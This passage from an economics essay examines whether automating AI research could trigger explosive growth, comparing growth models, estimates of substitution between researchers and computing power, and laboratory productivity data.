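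If some tasks stay human, output tends towards A × L, where L is labor and A is how productive people are once machines do the rest. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Output can still rise a good deal before that. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for 95% of costs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.3, output would be 3.6 times as high. If machines do everything, output tends towards B × K, where K is capital and B is how productive machines are. B and K both keep growing, and each helps the other grow, so growth explodes.

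For the next 75 years, however, the three futures look the same when the model follows the history of American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. As in the two-speed example, an observer could not tell from a long record of growth which of these economies they lived in.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March 2026 version, growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. An infinite income means only that the equations no longer describe a real economy. Bayesian Investor cites a later figure of 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30% because machines may take over tasks sooner than the model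 allows.

In the middle future, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself through ideas and automation. For private business, their parameters give

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × s/(1 − s))

where s is now the share of income that goes to capital in the long run. The ⅓ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, 0.5 is the effect of ideas on people, and 4.13 is their effect on machines. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the growth rate of the population.

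They put s at about 36% and Φ at 0.95. With a population growing by 1% a year, the economy eventually grows by 19% a year, but it takes a very long time to get there. This result is fragile, because a capital share of 38% would push Φ above 1. The preliminary draft's formula for s, 1/(µ(1 − σ)), also gives 41%, not 36%, for the values it prints, a µ of 3.46 and a σ of 0.3. Φ would then be 1.13, and the private business economy would explode too.

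In this model, the bottleneck can delay explosive growth by decades even when Φ is above 1. At the computer industry's pace of improvement, Φ is 2.06, and a simplified equation puts the explosion about 23 years away, but in the full simulation it takes about 40. Jones writes that growth accelerates only once the economy has automated "the vast majority" of its weak links. If even a few essential tasks stay human forever, the bottleneck prevents the explosion entirely.

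### Several loops at once

An economy contains more than one feedback loop, and loops that would die out separately can sustain each other. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with two loops, in which knowledge helps people find more knowledge and capital helps them produce more capital. The paper estimates that 1% more knowledge lowers the growth rate of knowledge by 3.4% of that rate, because new ideas get harder to find, and that 1% more capital lowers the growth rate of capital by 0.6% of that rate. But 1% more capital also speeds up the growth of knowledge by 0.1%, and 1% more knowledge speeds up the growth of capital by 1%.

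Their condition for an explosion amounts to the product of the two boosts being larger than the product of the two drags. In this economy the boosts multiply to 0.1 and the drags to 2.04, so it is nowhere near an explosion.

Automation reduces the drag on capital, because the economy can produce machines to do the work of people. If machines did all the work in production, the drag would fall from 0.6 to zero. Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models and similarly concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change, but might not cause it alone.

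Davidson and his colleagues then add AI to the model. The amount of AI labour is the quality of software times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. AI does a fraction f of the tasks in each of four areas, and growth is on course to explode if

0.5 × f(general research) + f(production) + f(software research) + 5 × f(chip research) > 1

Chip research has the largest weight because, by the paper's estimates, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly there than in the rest of the economy. Automating just over 20% of chip research would be enough on its own to make growth feed on itself, as would automating just over 13% of the tasks in all four areas. Automating all of software research would bring the economy exactly to that threshold, but software's weight is a rounded figure from estimates between about 0.8 and 1.3, so the actual result could be on either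 side.

The economists point out that none of this includes a bottleneck. They combine inputs with the Cobb–Douglas function, in which no single input caps output. They contrast this with a function for complements, in which output is just L when capital is unlimited and labour is fixed at L. Whether growth explodes at all could depend on which function is used.

In the later version of their work, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Growth explodes within six years, and they report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". In their model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, a bottleneck delays the explosion when machines can eventually take over the limiting tasks. They expect a much shorter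 delay than Jones and Tonetti do, and the crucial assumption is how quickly automation reaches those tasks.

Their 2025 slides close with a historical puzzle. Tractors meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people could build better tractors, yet farming hasn't set off explosive growth. One possible reason is that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate in the rest of the economy than in chips and software. Another is that something other than food was the limiting input. A third is that mechanized farming did put the economy on course for an explosion that hasn't arrived yet. Their condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only whether growth will eventually explode, not when.

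## AI research with cheap cognitive labour and scarce computing power

AI research needs someone to think of improvements, and it needs computers to test them on. A researcher with an idea for a better training method typically trains one small model with it and one without, then compares the two. If AI systems take over the thinking, cognitive labour becomes cheap, like the buns in Yudkowsky's example. People disagree about whether computing power for experiments would then be the bottleneck on progress, like the hot dogs.

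In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, describes one of the strongest objections to this scenario, which is that research eventually can't go any faster without more computing power, however many AI researchers there are. The usual reply is that extra thought can replace some experiments, because a careful researcher tests fewer bad ideas and learns more from each test. How far thought can replace experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and computing power.

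### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the spending of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compiled 27 yearly records from 2014 to 2024 and assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for its research. Under that assumption, they could infer σ from how much the companies increased computing power per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

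Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that the two inputs are good substitutes. Their second is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that the inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose a laboratory's staff stays constant while computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratory uses 400 times as much of it. σ is then about 2.6 when measured by total computing power (400 is roughly 10 to the power 2.6). But suppose the company's largest training run has also become 400 times bigger, and researchers need to test their ideas at close to that size. Each test then costs 40 times as much relative to a wage. The laboratory still runs the same number of tests per researcher, as if nothing could replace them, so σ is zero when measured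 by the number of tests.

The first estimate therefore counts computing power in raw operations, and the second counts it in experiments near the scale of the largest models. The choice matters because of what σ implies for growth. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

where F is research effort, a combination of labour and computing power. The exponent φ is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, the supply of labour grows with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. With the number of chips fixed, improvement becomes explosive under these conditions:

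| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ × (weight of labour) > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, extra labour can raise F only up to a ceiling, so an intelligence explosion would require better algorithms to make further improvements easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

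### Which estimate is more believable

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data, but they point out that taking the size of training runs into account changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. This is some reason to prefer the second estimate, though not a strong one, because training runs grew while computing power got cheaper, and 27 records from four companies are too few to separate the two trends.

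The second estimate also depends on a guess about the quantity it is meant to measure. Few companies publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run is constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

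Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different figure, which attributes 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in this ratio does not matter if it is the same every year, because the regression compares changes. But if companies now run many more experiments for each final training run than they did in 2016, the second estimate is unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. Even if those findings are taken at face value, possible errors in the data leave room for a σ of up to about 0.7.

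The main disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers already make some useful predictions from very small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Reducing the size of experiments by a constant factor doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions. But if AI researchers keep getting better at predicting from small tests, each experiment needs less and less computing power, so cognitive labour itself eases the computing bottleneck.

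Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Suppose an improvement doubles the number of AI researchers a chip can run and halves the computing power each experiment needs. Both inputs then double, so F doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 even with fixed proportions. This is a serious reply to the objection, but it requires experiments to stay the same size. If researchers use each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model, and have to test their next ideas on equally capable models, the larger experiments use up the gain. Algorithms for running a finished model may also improve at a different rate from algorithms for training one, and most experiments involve training.

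Computing power may also limit progress when a company uses its new algorithms to train a full-sized model. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They describe an extreme version in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. In that case, better algorithms would not raise capability until the company had more computing power for training. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers kept paying for larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

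### A slower loop without a ceiling

Even if σ is exactly 1 and nothing caps research effort, a fixed number of chips can stop research from accelerating. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate the returns to research effort, r (λ/(1 − φ) in the terms used above). If AI does all the research and labour is the only input that matters, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty range extends below 1 in two of them.

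*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates what these estimates imply. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and φ is −0.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out computing power and data. According to the paper, r may also be too high because it comes from years when companies were adding chips quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips.

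Ho and Whitfill also try a version that includes computing power. By their figures, a typical laboratory's algorithms become about 3 times better a year, while its staff grows 2.3-fold and its computing power 3.7-fold. They give computing power two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third, with a σ of 1. If only labour grows, the returns fall to about a third of their previous value, which is below 1.

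Applying the same weights to the year-and-a-half calculation lowers the effective λ from 1.40 to 0.47, so each doubling takes 46% longer than the last instead of 24% less time. The nine doublings then take more than 23 years instead of 17 months. This is extra arithmetic, not a forecast from either paper. Whether labour has a weight of one third or one therefore matters as much as anything in this debate, and it is a separate issue from whether σ is below 1.

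Real companies keep adding chips, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so AI could still improve quickly as long as that growth continues.

Unlike the free buns, AI labour uses up some of the scarce input, because it runs on the same kind of chips as the experiments. A company that moves a third of its chips from experiments to AI researchers has a third less computing power for testing. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, this cuts research effort by 24%, and the company has to multiply its research labour by 2.25 to make up for the loss, which may be easy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that OpenAI could generate enough text to match about 20 million researchers, if AI systems of expert quality cost as much to run as today's do. But even a thousandfold increase in labour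 would raise research effort only 7.6-fold after the loss of experiments.

The paper also presents a thought experiment in which AI research has a tenth as many researchers as today, or they work at a tenth of the speed. This would probably slow progress dramatically, but it is a weak guide to the effect of multiplying research labour by ten. If σ is 0.5 and labour makes up a third of costs, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 75%, while multiplying it by ten raises research effort by only 43%.

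### What free labour would be worth

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) studies the same problem for research in general. (He is not the Chad Jones of the growth models.) In his model, the pace of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the tasks depend on each other. For the last factor he favours a value equivalent to a σ of 0.5, based partly on an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, whose median estimate was close to that value. The study looked at differences between members of research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

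About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at the tasks behind that spending, progress would be 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of those tasks, and the rest needed microscopes, buildings and materials, progress would be 1.44 times faster. Taking over tasks from people makes a bigger difference. Infinitely capable AI would speed up progress at most 4-fold if it automated a quarter of human research tasks, and at most 225-fold if it automated 90% of them. To speed up progress tenfold, it would have to automate roughly half.

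Jones gets 2.25 where the formula for a fixed input would give 1.5, because he holds the research budget constant, so money saved on one task can pay for more of another. The table applies both assumptions to an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, so the table shows what happens to research effort if that third becomes free.

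| σ | Number of chips fixed | Budget fixed, more chips at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1.5 |
| 0.3 | × 1.2 | × 1.8 |
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 2.25 |
| 0.7 | × 2.6 | × 3.9 |
| 0.9 | × 38 | × 58 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The right-hand column is always one and a half times the left, because the company can spend its salary savings on chips. The company gets this gain only once, and only if someone has extra chips to sell. If every AI company tried to buy them at once, the price would rise and the result would be nearer the left-hand column.

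Jones suggests that software design could be an exception to severe bottlenecks, because nearly all of the work is thinking. AI research has costs closer to those of a laboratory science, although its researchers also spend much of their time at a keyboard. Labour takes about two thirds of the budget in ordinary research, by Jones's figures, but only about a third in the AI estimate. Free labour would therefore help an average research laboratory more than an AI company if σ were the same in both.

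### Tasks that still need people

The calculations so far treat AI researchers as a full replacement for human ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption. He objects that simpler models treat a large enough crowd of beginners as equal to one outstanding researcher. In his model, AI progress helps research by raising *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much of that work it does per unit of computing power.

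An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both returns have to be above 1.

To measure efficiency, he combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given result has fallen. They suggest that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

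Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. He combines these horizons with the lengths of 96 test tasks and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He counts only the 46% of the growth in horizons that came from software. With a σ of 0.61 between tasks, the return is 3.45. It would still be about 1.35 if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, because people would concentrate on the rapidly shrinking set of tasks left to them.

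When he varied all the inputs over the range of published estimates, both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. He considers another result more robust, which is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations and is therefore the more likely limit. Better data on efficiency would also reduce the uncertainty more than better data on anything else. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

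The high figure for capability depends on the model's assumption that AI will automate tasks in order of length, at a steady rate, until almost none are left. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined pieces of software and research work with a known length. The pattern may not last, since a small group of tasks that are hard to automate for some reason other than length would break it. Judging which line of research deserves a year of effort may be one such task.

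Tadepalli acknowledges that he also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his 49% figure does not rebut Davidson's objection. The efficiency return is so close to 1 that even a modest limit from experiments would push it below 1, and Ho and Whitfill's weights would push it far below.

Other inputs might also limit progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions training runs that take three months or more, so a laboratory that needed a new run for each round of improvement would complete about four rounds a year at most. It could avoid some of the wait by improving a model it had already trained. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Systems that write code or prove theorems can produce new training data by trying things and checking the results, but in biology the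 check may require a slow experiment.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have already automated much of their own work, so their records should show signs of a bottleneck if there is one. Anthropic says that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the company also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Yet Anthropic also reports no sustained twofold acceleration.

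These statements are compatible. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would double the pace of research only if coding had taken up half of the researchers' time. If 26% of the work became instantaneous, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the work would go 1.35 times as fast. Even that figure may be too high, since AI could be doing some tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

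Employees' own estimates are higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview said the model made them about 4 times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure of 4 is very likely an overestimate, but they use it to estimate a productivity gain of 9% for each point on the capability index. They spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points that Anthropic's best public models gained between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching their threshold of 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

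The estimate of 9% a point assumes that computing power isn't a bottleneck, so the true figure is probably lower still. A worker who is 4 times as productive doesn't produce 4 times as much research if the experiments take as long as before. With labour's weight at one third and a σ of 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 59%, or about 3% a point. But the return on the latest points could be much higher than the average over all 16.

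How companies use their chips may be more informative than what their employees say, because using chips badly is expensive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently believes that AI labour has become more valuable to it. That is hard to explain if extra labour is useless without more experiments. But OpenAI didn't say what the share was, and it may still be small.

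### More code and more software

Programming outside the AI laboratories offers a similar test, since AI made one step easier while people kept doing much of the rest. A study by He and colleagues (July 2026) followed 802 developers whose pull requests doubled. These are proposed changes to a program's code, which someone else usually reviews before they become part of the program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) also looked at later steps and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

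The gap between coding and releases is what we would expect if reviewing, testing and deciding what to build had become the limiting inputs, but it doesn't show that they cap output. With a σ of 1, where there is no cap, a 180% increase in the supply of an input with a quarter of the weight would also raise output by 30%. The gap shows that coding is only part of what a release needs, but not what would happen if coding became a hundred times cheaper.

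The gap could also have causes unrelated to complements. A large program takes months to finish, so some releases may not have appeared yet. If so, releases should catch up with coding activity over the next year or two, whereas a bottleneck would make the gap persist. Developers may also have used AI for work they had considered not worth doing, such as tidying old code or building tools for themselves. The extra code would then be worth less on average than their earlier code, and some of it would never be meant for release.

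Counts of code can also overstate output. A developer can double the number of pull requests by splitting each change in two, without doing any more work, and AI systems often write longer code than a person would. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly 8 times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the gain that its staff reported in their own productivity. Downloads can understate improvements because users have limited time to try new programs, so total downloads could stay flat even if the programs became much better. Flat downloads would then reflect limited demand rather than a shortage of an input to software production.

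The drop from coding activity to releases is the more relevant of the two gaps for AI research. A laboratory that improves its own training code needs the code to work, but doesn't need the public to download it. If reviewing and testing hold back ordinary software, they probably hold back AI research too, where a test may occupy thousands of chips.

### Varying labour and computing power directly

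Historical data can't separate these explanations well, because companies added staff, chips and better algorithms at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to assign researchers and experimental computing power to teams at random, as in the fertilizer trial. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomising computing budgets. A cheaper approach would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

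However, doubling labour may be too small an increase to consider. The table shows how extra labour affects research effort when the number of chips is fixed and labour initially accounts for a third of costs.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 1.20 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| 1 | × 1.26 | × 2.2 | × 10 |
| 2.58 | × 1.30 | × 3.2 | × 174 |

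A trial with twice the labour could rule out fixed proportions, but research teams vary too much for it to tell the other three rows apart. Ten times the labour would separate them easily. A company is unlikely to hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could give some teams ten times as many AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour this way because it is cheaper. The experimenters would have to count the chips that the AI researchers run on. Otherwise, a team could appear to do without computing power while using more of it than any other team.
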